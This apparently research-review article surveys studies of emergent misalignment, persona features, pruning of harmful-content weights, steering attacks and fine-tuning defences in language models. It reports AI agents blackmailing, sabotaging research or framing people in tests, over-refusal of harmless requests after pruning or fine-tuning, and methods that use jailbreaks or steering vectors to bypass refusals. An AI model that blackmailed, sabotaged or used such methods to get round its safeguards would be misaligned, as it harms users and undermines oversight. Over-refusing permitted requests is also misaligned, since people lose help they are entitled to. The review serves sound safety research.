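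OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes the reverse search, which looked for features that had become less active. Many of them concern explanations, answers and practical advice. The feature whose activity fell most is strongly active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring its activity reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with almost no loss of coherence.

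However, subtracting many of these features from the original model did little to misalign it. If good and bad were two ends of a single scale, adding and subtracting the features should have had opposite effects. The asymmetry suggests that becoming misaligned involves both weakening the assistant character and strengthening another one.

### From villains on the web to villains in the chatbot

The persona explanation assumes that the characters come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the sources of these characters. They first repeated the search for features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. About a fifth of the features they selected caused misalignment when added. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared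 with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

Vetter and colleagues chose these features by hand from short descriptions, and most of the features that changed during training had no obvious link to misalignment. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that researchers who describe models in human terms often overinterpret behaviour without enough causal tests. A control by Vetter and colleagues partly answers this concern, because steering with random features from the same pool almost never caused coherent misalignment.

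They then searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. These included stories about villains, accounts of domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on lightly edited versions of these documents did not make the models coherently misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a chatbot wrote from the same documents produced coherently misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time. In the model that reached 10.4%, questions and answers based on random documents produced at most about 4%. Villainous content therefore matters, but it seems to cause misalignment only when its form connects it to the assistant's role.

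The human documents may have failed because people wrote them or because they were not natural answers to questions. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a website where readers vote on answers. The lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, so the data doesn't have to come from a chatbot to have this effect. The highest-rated answers also caused some misalignment, so the answers' poor quality can't explain all of the effect.

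### Telling a character from a scale of value

A persona can also appear as a direction in the activations, so finding a direction doesn't decide between the two explanations. They predict different moral judgments. If the model judges actions along a good-versus-bad direction, reversing that direction should make it judge cruelty to be good in every context. A model playing a villain can still recognise that poisoning people is wrong. It would therefore favour the persona explanation if misaligned models still judged strangers' conduct correctly, and favour a reversed direction if their judgments reversed too.

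Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a similar test in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They asked misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-32B to rate the harmfulness of other models' answers. The models rated harmless answers too high and harmful ones too low. That could mean their scale of harm is distorted, but any unreliable judge whose ratings drift towards the middle would show the same pattern.

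Their other tests concern whether the models describe themselves as the villains they seem to be. Each model had to choose which of two descriptions fitted it better, one of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI. The "harmful answers" column gives the share of questions on which the worst of ten answers was harmful:

| Training data | Harmful answers | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
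| Financial, medical or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The model trained on financial advice also recognised its very harmful answers as its own 99% of the time, while the insecure-code model did so only 14%. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that narrow training doesn't produce one coherent malicious persona. Almost any answer would fit the persona theory if its defenders allowed for malicious personas that lie about themselves.

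The split also matches the source of the data. The financial, medical and sports sets come from one research group, and the legal and security sets come from another, which filtered out openly harmful answers. The difference in self-description may therefore depend more on how openly harmful the training answers were than on their subject.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, isolated the effect of the speaker more carefully. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing a careful speaker. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code and medicine, and found subspaces, meaning planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents,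 that overlapped far more than random ones would (0.51 compared with 0.0008).

Removing the shared part from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the shared part to the original model caused it to give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning causes misalignment through a structure the model already had.

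This result is weaker evidence that the structure is a character. "Reckless" and "careful" also differ in value, so the contrast between them reflects both character and value. The treated model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, so the ablation may have prevented it from learning any bad conduct, narrow or broad. When Nadaf removed the structure only after training, misalignment fell by 36%, which leaves most of the finished model's misbehaviour unexplained.

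Nadaf also repeated the comparison between insecure code and the same code written for a class. The first training step on the insecure version moved the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the class version. But after full training, the class-version models gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% for the insecure-code models. Both the persona explanation and the hypothesis rely on the original result as evidence that apparent intent matters, but that result may not hold in smaller models.

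Fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to play distinct characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models answer the same question less consistently when playing the same character. Some bad answers could therefore come from an assistant persona that has become less distinct, rather than from a well-defined villain persona.

### Distance from the training data

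The explanation from similarity needs neither a scale of value nor a character. A model that learns to answer some prompts badly will answer similar prompts badly too. Li and colleagues tested this with 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the activation x at the end of each prompt and the average activation c over the training prompts, and calculated

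distance = 1 − cos(x, c)

Another model rated how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the mean rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answers was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to receive more evil answers. The correlation was only −0.07 in the original models, so the fine-tuning must have created the pattern.

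The correlation looks much weaker for single prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores within groups of up to 20, which cancels most of the variation that distance doesn't explain. If distance explains a share s of the variance between single prompts, it explains about

s / (s + (1 − s)/20)

of the variance between groups of 20. A correlation of −0.73 corresponds to a share of 0.53 between groups. That makes s about 0.05, for a correlation of roughly −0.23 between single prompts. Distance predicts which kinds of prompt are at risk, but says little about any particular one.

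How open-ended a prompt is may also explain some of the effect. Requests for advice leave more room for a harmful answer than requests for a translation, and they are more similar to the advice data sets. This can't explain the result for insecure code, where Li and colleagues found no such link.

Zhang and colleagues support the general idea with a different measure. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions, and the shifts were more similar when the activations had overlapped more before fine-tuning. Those earlier activations also predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in how well aligned or harmless the answers to individual questions would be. A prompt's activations evidently contain more useful information than their distance from an average.

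When Li and colleagues added a random token to the end of a question, the answers could become much more or less evil, but the distance measure hardly predicted the change. A direction they fitted to the evilness scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

The larger gap in this explanation is that distance depends only on the prompts. Training on good and bad answers to the same medical questions gives the same distances, yet only the bad answers make a model broadly misaligned. Similarity can predict where what the model learns will spread, but something else has to explain what it learns.

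### Whether distance rules out a persona

Li and colleagues argue that a model with an evil persona would be evil everywhere, so its behaviour should not depend on distance from the training data. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which were either instructed to be evil or given eight example conversations with evil answers. The average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples. They conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from adopting a persona.

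The correlation with distance varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the instruction to be evil, it was +0.69 in Gemma but −0.66 in OLMo. So in one of the four models, the correlation was as strong with a prompted persona as it was after fine-tuning (−0.65).

The comparison with the example conversations is also biased against the persona account. In all three conditions, distance was measured from the insecure-code data, which the models given examples were never shown. If similarity determines how those models behave, distance should be measured from the eight example questions.

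A persona doesn't have to be active all the time. Fine-tuning could teach a model to adopt a villain persona often on prompts like those in the training data and rarely on very different ones. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises experiments consistent with this, in which diluting the bad data or training on harmless data afterwards hid misalignment from general tests, but it remained on prompts that resembled the original training context. The results of Li and colleagues count against a permanent change of character but are compatible with a conditional one.

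A researcher could test the conditional version by measuring how active the toxic persona feature is on prompts increasingly unlike the training data. If the feature's activity falls along with misalignment, and removing the feature makes misalignment stop varying with similarity, then similarity determines when the persona appears, which in turn determines what the model says. If the feature is equally active on similar and dissimilar prompts but only the similar ones get harmful answers, the persona explains much less of the misalignment.

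## What happens when the weights behind one kind of harm are removed

If a model uses the same weights to write malware and hate speech, deleting the ones it needs for malware should also damage its ability to write hate speech. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. The method, pruning, sets individual weights to zero, whereas ablating a direction usually changes only the activations.

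### Scoring each weight

Orgad and colleagues started with 412 harmful requests and had each model answer them with its refusals disabled. For every weight W, they then calculated

score = W × (gradient of the loss with respect to W)

The loss is again −ln p, where p is now the probability of the harmful answer. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight W increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about −score. Removing a weight with a strongly negative score therefore raises the loss and makes harmful answers less probable, which means the weight supports them.

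They repeated the calculation on 412 ordinary instructions with harmless answers, this time ignoring the sign, and protected the weights with the largest scores. These invented numbers show how the two scores combine:

| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful answers | Score | Size of score on ordinary answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.04 | −0.020 | 0.001 | Removed |
| B | 0.8 | −0.03 | −0.024 | 0.040 | Kept, because ordinary answers need it |
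| C | −0.3 | −0.05 | +0.015 | 0.001 | Kept, because it works against harmful answers |

Removing weight A raises the loss by about 0.02, which makes the harmful answer about 2% less probable.

The method removes about 0.0005% of a model's weights, or roughly 40,000 of Llama's 8 billion. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect on harmful answers or on general ability. Removing the weights ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harmful answers, but by less than removing the chosen ones did.

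### From malware to hate speech

Many harmful requests belong to more than one category, such as a request for malware that steals personal data, which concerns both malware and privacy. To test whether the weights behind malware matter for privacy violations, Orgad and colleagues scored the weights only on malware requests that did not involve privacy. They then tested the pruned model only on privacy requests that did not involve malware, and checked the sorting by hand. Orgad (2026) explained in a talk that some pairs of categories are missing because too few requests were left after sorting.

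In every pair of harms the researchers tested, removing the weights found with one kind substantially reduced harmful answers of the other kind. For example, removing the malware weights also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The test requests came from a separate collection, and the researchers used jailbreaks because the models would otherwise have refused most of the requests. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving low scores to refusals and to answers that complied but contained nothing useful.

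The sets of weights for different kinds of harm also overlap. Orgad and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 weights that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. The index was close to zero between a kind of harm and a harmless control task, answering trivia questions. It was consistently higher between two kinds of harm.

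Trivia is a weak control because many of the harmful answers are guides with numbered steps, so they differ from trivia answers in form as well as in harmfulness. Harmless guides to baking or bicycle repair would be a better comparison. Protecting the weights that ordinary instructions need should reduce the effect of this difference in form, but only for weights that score high enough to be protected.

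A low harmfulness score can also have different causes. Orgad reported that the pruned 14B Qwen model produced gibberish when it received harmful requests but stayed coherent on other subjects. Scores could fall in every category because the removed weights supported a common ability to write harmful content, or because the model still recognises every harmful request but breaks down when it tries to answer.

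Pruning did not completely remove the ability to give harmful answers, so other weights must also support it. Under the strongest combination of jailbreaks, Llama's score on the separate collection fell from 0.67 to 0.35 after pruning, and the pruned 32B Qwen model still scored 0.46.

### Why safety training may create the sharing

If the shared weights come from moral judgments in the training text, as the hypothesis would suggest, base models should have them too. Orgad and colleagues did not test transfer between kinds of harm in base models, but they did measure how cleanly they could separate harmful answers from ordinary abilities. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness they achieved without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 10 percentage points:

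| Model | Reduction under a single jailbreak | Reduction with refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 95% | 97% |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 47% | not tested |
| OLMo-3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo-3 7B, after preference training | 98% | 94% |
| OLMo-3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 18% | not tested |
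| Mistral 7B, chat | 90% | 40% |

The last column matters because pruning can lower the harmfulness score just by making a model refuse more. In OLMo-3 after supervised fine-tuning, pruning raised the refusal rate from 46% to 96%, and most of the drop in harmfulness disappeared once the researchers disabled refusals. The drop remained only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Mistral's chat model, which had no explicit safety training, resembles OLMo-3 before preference training.

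Safety training rewards a similar response to fraud, slurs and weapons, even though their subjects and wording differ. The network could therefore use shared weights for these harms because of that training, rather than because of moral judgments in the pretraining text.

The side effects of pruning fit this explanation. Orgad and colleagues asked harmless questions about financial advice. Models also learn to refuse some requests on this subject, such as those about insider trading. Pruning raised Llama's refusal rate on the harmless questions from 2% to 70%. The 14B Qwen model still answered most of them, but it apologised first 73% of the time, which it never did before pruning. Ordinary financial questions aren't immoral, so the pruned weights seem to be linked to subjects where the model has learned to refuse some requests.

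But this inference has a large gap, because a base model could use one mechanism for all kinds of harm and also need it for ordinary tasks. Pruning could not isolate that mechanism, so the model would look poorly organised even though its harmful abilities already shared it. The same problem affects the results on model size. Pruning could not separate harmful answers from ordinary abilities in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. It could in the 7 billion model, but with a significant loss of ordinary abilities, and it separated them best in the 14 billion and 32 billion models. This comparison shows only that harmful abilities become easier to remove as models grow, not that they become more shared, as Orgad and colleagues infer.

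The base version of Qwen2.5 14B is an exception, with a reduction of 97%, about the same as its chat version. It already refused 48% of the harmful requests before pruning, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that its pretraining text contained examples of refusals. That would fit an origin in safety data, but the experiment can't confirm it. They acknowledge that a controlled training experiment would be needed to show whether preference training itself causes the separation.

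Safety training might also build on a notion of bad that the model already has, since several studies found overlapping moral directions in base models. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), which removes parameters linked to unsafe behaviour by another method, describes that behaviour as inherited from pretraining. A model could learn to write harmful text in pretraining and acquire the separation later. In OLMo-3, the separation that survives without refusals appeared only after preference training. The moral subspace that Reblitz-Richardson tracked hardly moved during that training, so the separation probably doesn't come from a change in that subspace.

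### Writing harmful text and recognising it

The shared weights affect what a model can write much more than what it can recognise as harmful. Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights for harmful answers and then asked the models to identify harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them:

| Measure | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after | Qwen 14B before | Qwen 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
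| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |

The pruned models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, so the researchers had to bypass refusals to get these results. They describe the models' ability to recognize and explain harm as largely preserved. That is mostly fair, but the pruned Llama model wrongly called about a third of harmless requests harmful.

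The models kept most of their judgment of what is bad without the shared weights, which counts against the idea that those weights contain it. Kabir and Tiganj's models likewise kept their judgment of harm after they stopped refusing.

Refusal also depends on mostly different weights from writing harmful answers. The sets of weights for writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining and recognising harm had Jaccard indices below 0.033, so two sets of equal size would share at most about 6% of their weights. Pruning the refusal weights in just five to seven consecutive layers removed refusals as effectively as pruning them everywhere. For harmful answers, matching the full effect required pruning in half of Llama's layers, and no half was enough in either Qwen model. Refusal therefore seems to rely on a narrow mechanism, as the work on refusal directions suggested, while the ability to write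 harmful text is spread more widely through the network.

However, refusal is less separate from understanding. When the researchers removed refusal weights with their own method, the quality of explanations fell from 4.6 to 3.0 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.7 in Qwen. Explanations also got worse under another version, which removed about 2,600 times as many weights and so may have caused wider damage. After that version, Qwen explained that a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

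### Emergent misalignment depends on different weights

Orgad and colleagues used the same approach on emergent misalignment, with data sets of bad medical, risky financial and reckless sports advice. They found the weights that supported bad advice in one domain and removed them from the original chatbot before fine-tuning it on bad advice. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was outside the subject of the training data, so a bad investment tip from the model trained on financial advice would not count.

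Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment. In most cases, pruning weights found in a different domain worked about as well as pruning those found in the training domain, and the sets of weights from these domains overlapped more with each other than with the trivia weights. Pruning random weights did not reduce the misalignment.

The pruned models still learned to give bad advice in the training domain, about as strongly as the unpruned ones, whereas Nadaf's ablation stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all. The removed weights seem to matter for the spread of bad behaviour but not for learning the narrow behaviour. This fits the earlier finding that a narrow solution exists but ordinary training tends to produce the broad one. Removing the weights may make the broad solution less available.

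The three data sets share a format as well as bad content, so format may explain some of the overlap, as it may for misalignment directions. Orgad and colleagues left out insecure code because earlier work had found that, in these model families, it causes emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for programming. Their results therefore don't show that bad advice and bad code depend on the same weights.

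In another experiment, removing the weights for answering harmful requests only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, and by much less than removing the bad-advice weights did. If one notion of bad controlled both behaviours, the removal should have prevented emergent misalignment. Compliance with harmful requests and emergent misalignment therefore seem to depend on largely different weights, which fits the differences in behaviour that Betley and colleagues found.

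The researchers originally linked harmful content and emergent misalignment more closely. In an earlier abstract for *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, still on the conference page, they argued that the compact set of weights for harmful content explains emergent misalignment. But Orgad had already said in the talk, in February 2026, that the two involve "not the same weights". The evidence that weights are shared within each behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that they are shared between the two.

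### What removing weights can't show

Pruning shows that several kinds of harmful answer need some of the same weights. It doesn't show that pushing a model toward one kind also pushes it toward the others, because weights can be necessary for both insults and fraud without being enough to make a change in one affect the other. An audience member asked Orgad what would happen if the weights were made larger instead of set to zero, but Orgad had not tried it.

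The removed weights are necessary only in a limited sense, because fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored part of the pruned models' ability to write harmful answers. The models regained more of it when the researchers added a jailbreak. Fine-tuning could change the zeroed weights, so it may have rebuilt the old mechanism or created another one. Some of the recovered answers had the form of a harmful guide but no usable content, and a second model judged them less useful to a malicious user than answers from unpruned models.

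To test whether shared weights spread the effect of training from one kind of harm to another, a researcher could fine-tune two copies of a model to comply with requests for insults. Both copies would learn from the same examples, but training would change only the shared weights in the first and an equal number of other weights in the second. The researcher would stop training each copy at the same rate of compliance with insults, then measure its refusals of fraud. If those refusals weakened much more in the first copy, it would show that training on insults weakened them through the shared weights.

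## What this means for safety training

Researchers have warned that if many kinds of good behaviour depend on the same part of a model, a single change could damage all of them. Researchers have also suggested that this could help train models better, because teaching a model one kind of good behaviour could improve the others.

### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin give the warning in an opinion column, *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024). They argue that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier it may become for someone else to turn the model against those values. The argument has three steps:

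1. A model can't know what is good without knowing what is bad, and developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour.
2. Alignment training therefore sharpens the model's distinction between good and bad, and separates it from everything else the model represents.
3. Once the distinction is isolated, an attacker can reverse it without changing the model in other ways.

West and Aydin illustrate this with attacks on a model's activations, prompts and answers. Adding a fixed vector to the activations can turn a neutral answer about Vladimir Putin into a favourable one, and subtracting it can produce a hostile one. This attack requires only a direction for one political subject, but if the hypothesis is right, a single vector could reverse a model's conduct on every subject. Persistent prompting can draw a chatbot into a malicious persona. A second model can also rewrite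 a chatbot's answers to fit opposing values, regardless of how the chatbot represents good and bad.

Models learn much of the difference between good and bad before alignment training. BERT's embeddings ranked actions from good to bad even though the model had no safety training. The evidence on whether later training sharpens the distinction is mixed. Yu and colleagues found that it made moral foundations easier to separate in some models and harder in others. The pruning experiments support West and Aydin better, because harmful answers became much easier to separate from ordinary abilities after preference training. However, that separation also let the researchers remove much of the harmful ability, so it can help defenders as well as attackers.

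How easily someone can reverse a model's distinction between good and bad depends on what they measure. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of Qwen2.5 7B's activations, the model's moral ratings agreed less with people's but did not reverse. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had more success changing what a model writes. In *The Straight and Narrow*, they computed a direction from caring to uncaring conduct in Llama 3.1 and pushed the activations along it while the model continued short scenes. The share of continuations that another model judged immoral rose from 14% to 67%.

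Pushing a model also damages its general ability. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) found that the effect on alignment grows in proportion to the length of the added vector, while the loss of helpfulness grows with its square. Small pushes can therefore do little damage, but a large reversal would probably change the model in other ways.

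Bad behaviour seems relatively easy to induce. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that deception, power seeking and inventing facts were among the behaviours that steering changed most easily. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a steering vector derived from one narrow task caused broad misalignment in several model families, though the severity varied a lot.

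Neither result shows that better-aligned models are easier to reverse. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that the distance between the two groups of activations used to compute a vector did not predict how well steering worked. This is some evidence against the paradox, but how cleanly the groups separate also depends on how widely the activations spread within each group. The paper also compared behaviours, whereas the paradox is about models with more or less alignment training. A researcher could test it by measuring how large a push checkpoints from throughout one model's alignment training need to reach the same rate of misaligned answers. If the paradox holds, later checkpoints should need smaller pushes.

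### Teaching good behaviour that carries over

The best evidence that good behaviour can spread comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested models as agents in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained it further on different kinds of data:

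| Further training | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining the ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the advice data, the model advises a user who faces a dilemma, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma itself and can act on it. Training on the advice data still improved the model's own conduct as much as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on situations like the tests lowered the test scores without reducing misalignment on the separate audits, which made the tests less useful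 for detecting problems.

A shared notion of good could explain why training a model on advice to other people affects its own conduct. But then learning to resist blackmail should also improve conduct elsewhere, and that narrow training did not. The quality of the reasoning in the training data seems to matter a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, barely better than with no further training.

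Other results in the study support a persona explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. They tried to change the model's expectations of AI behavior by training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. A large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

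Similarity to the training data also played a part. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations without agent tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to safety training made the models improve somewhat faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were useless for the requests. The spread of good behaviour therefore has the same three possible explanations as the spread of bad behaviour.

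### How reliable the carry-over is

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Midtraining usually means training on documents after pretraining but before a model learns to act as an assistant. OpenAI trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs. The documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The two kinds of documents led to similar scores on realistic tests of chatbots and agents. Kutasov and colleagues may have gotten better results because they wrote their documents around a detailed character and its reasons for acting, while OpenAI used another group's documents.

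Anthropic reports in *Model Spec Midtraining* that models generalise better from alignment training if they first learn the content of their specification, the document that describes their intended behaviour. This fits the idea that a model needs a description of the whole character to connect the separate training examples.

Training aimed at a single failure can carry over to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in larger models. The important test of the shared-direction hypothesis would be whether a method developed against deception also reduces sycophancy.

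Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more cautious, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which looked for the training methods that generalise best and found that the obvious one was not among them. Training may be able to produce linked virtues, but developers can't assume that a given kind of training will do so.

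The website If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book warning about superintelligent AI, describes the evidence that good behaviours are linked as a small reason for optimism. According to the site, the links should make relatively weak AIs more useful but probably would not make a superintelligence safe. One reason is that a "goodness" direction might represent something that usually accompanies goodness, such as agreement with the social consensus. A powerful AI that pursued that instead of goodness could do great harm where the two differ.

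The studies of evaluative directions give this objection some support. Cho and colleagues found that moral judgments were entangled with grammar and price in some models, so a direction computed from good and bad examples can carry other information. But flaws in a small model's direction don't show how far a more capable model's concept of goodness would differ from human values. The website's other objection, that having a concept of goodness doesn't make a model act on it, has stronger evidence. Kabir and Tiganj's models complied with requests they still recognised as serious violations.

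### What to test after a change

Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals in one domain can also weaken them for kinds of harm that are absent from the training data, so a developer who tests only the domain they changed can miss most of the damage. They also need to test harmless requests, because the model may start refusing those. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on harmful data, the models complied with 95% of requests for malicious code on average. Their refusal rate on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, rose from 4% to 59%.

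After the training, the models refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. If the training had only shifted every request along one refusal direction, they would have refused fewer of both. A developer who counted only total refusals could have concluded that little had changed.

Attempts to remove harmful behaviour can also cause unnecessary refusals. After Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind harmful answers, Llama refused most of their harmless questions about finance. Even without pruning, Llama 3.1 refused to tell a user where to take a sick dog to be put down. Tests after a safety fix should therefore include harmless requests on related subjects, especially those that share words with harmful ones.

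### Protecting the decision to refuse

Tian and colleagues propose a defence called SafeHold for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The company chooses eight harmful prompts and records the original model's probabilities for the first token of each answer. During fine-tuning, it adds two terms to the training loss:

loss = loss on the customer's data + 0.6 × change in the first token's probabilities + loss on a complete refusal

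The first added term is a KL divergence, like the penalty that researchers used to confine a model's bad advice to medicine. The second trains the model to write a full refusal to each of the eight prompts, which is necessary because a model can start to refuse and then comply. In one fine-tuned model, the initial probability of refusal was at least 90% for 32 requests, but the model went on to provide harmful content for 22 of them.

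Tian and colleagues compared several versions of the defence, averaging compliance over five models and three benchmarks of malicious code:

| What the training protects | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| First token's probabilities | 72% |
| First token's probabilities and first token of a refusal | 62% |
| Complete refusal | 43% |
| First token's probabilities and complete refusal | 23% |

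The original models complied 52% of the time, so the full defence made them safer than they were before the harmful training. They also refused only 2.7% of the harmless XSTest requests.

These results may be somewhat optimistic. Tian and colleagues tested different weights on the complete refusal using the same benchmarks as their main results, and the default weight gave the lowest average compliance. Halving it raised one model's compliance from 35% to 70%, and doubling it raised compliance to 59%. They also compared the versions using one random seed, although Cao and colleagues found that the seed alone can change compliance considerably.

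SafeHold relies on a shared refusal mechanism, because eight examples can protect refusals of many other requests only if those refusals have something in common. That common feature doesn't have to be a moral judgment. All the harmful test requests concerned malicious code, so the tests don't show whether SafeHold also preserves refusals about fraud or cruelty. SafeHold can't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune such a model without the added terms.

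### Strengthening the moral representation

Hu and colleagues try to make a model safer by changing its moral representation as it answers. They used a chatbot to write English and Chinese sentences about virtue and vice in the five moral foundations that Yu and colleagues studied. In one pair, a person at an animal shelter either volunteers to help or ignores the animals. For each foundation, they subtracted the mean activation for vice from the mean for virtue to get a moral vector. Unlike the contrasts between moral and neutral text, these vectors distinguish virtue from vice within each foundation.

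A probe trained to sort sentences into ten classes, virtue and vice for each foundation, reached 65.6% accuracy at layer 17, compared with 10% for guessing. Adding the care vector raised the probe's probability of care virtue by 0.113. The fairness and loyalty vectors also raised the probability of authority virtue, so steering in one domain can partly affect another. Every vector lowered the probability of sanctity vice, but this is weaker evidence of a shared direction because the ten probabilities add up to 1, so raising one must lower others.

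The defence, Adaptive Moral Fusion, uses the probe to decide which vectors to add:

weight for a foundation = λ × max(0, probability of vice − 0.2)

λ sets the overall strength. If the probe gives a probability of 0.5 to vice in care, 0.3 to vice in fairness and less than 0.2 to vice in the others, the defence adds 0.3λ times the care vector and 0.1λ times the fairness vector. If every probability is below 0.2, it changes nothing.

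With this defence, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 19.66% of the requests on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and wrongly refused 2.00% of the requests on XSTest. Both rates were lower than without the defence. However, 0.2 was the threshold that gave the best results on these two benchmarks, so the defence could perform worse on new requests.

A fixed vector that averaged the five virtues helped less than the adaptive version. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to conflicts between foundations. For example, a son who avenges his mother by killing the man who robbed her is loyal but does harm. Such conflicts would count against a single moral direction. But the adaptive version also acts only when the probe detects vice, and that alone could explain its advantage. Adding the averaged vector only when the probe detects vice would separate the two explanations.

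It is also unclear why adding virtue vectors should cause refusals. If a model refuses because it represents a request as bad, making that representation more virtuous should make the model more willing to help. The vectors may instead affect how the model represents its own conduct. Many of the training sentences describe what "I" did, so the vectors could partly represent a virtuous speaker, which would be closer to a persona than to a judgment of the request.

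The defence depends on moral representations affecting refusal, but it doesn't require all domains to share one direction. Hu and colleagues tested it only on Llama 3.1, the model in which Reblitz-Richardson found the strongest link between refusal and moral content. The defence may work less well in a model like OLMo-3, where the link is weaker. Hu and colleagues also warn that attackers could reverse the vectors to produce harmful text.

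### Using several independent safeguards

A third approach is to make sure no single change can disable every safeguard. Tian and colleagues mention work on making the safety pathways inside a model more redundant. A developer could also use a separate model to screen requests and answers.

The benefit depends on how independently the safeguards fail. Suppose that each of two safeguards misses a harmful request with probability q, and that their failures have correlation ρ. The probability that both miss it is

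q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time (q = 0.1), both fail 1% of the time if their failures are unrelated, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if they always fail together. Two detectors that depend on the same moral direction could fail together even if developers trained them on different kinds of harm. Combining safeguards therefore works best if the shared-direction hypothesis is false, or if developers can train safeguards that don't share a representation.

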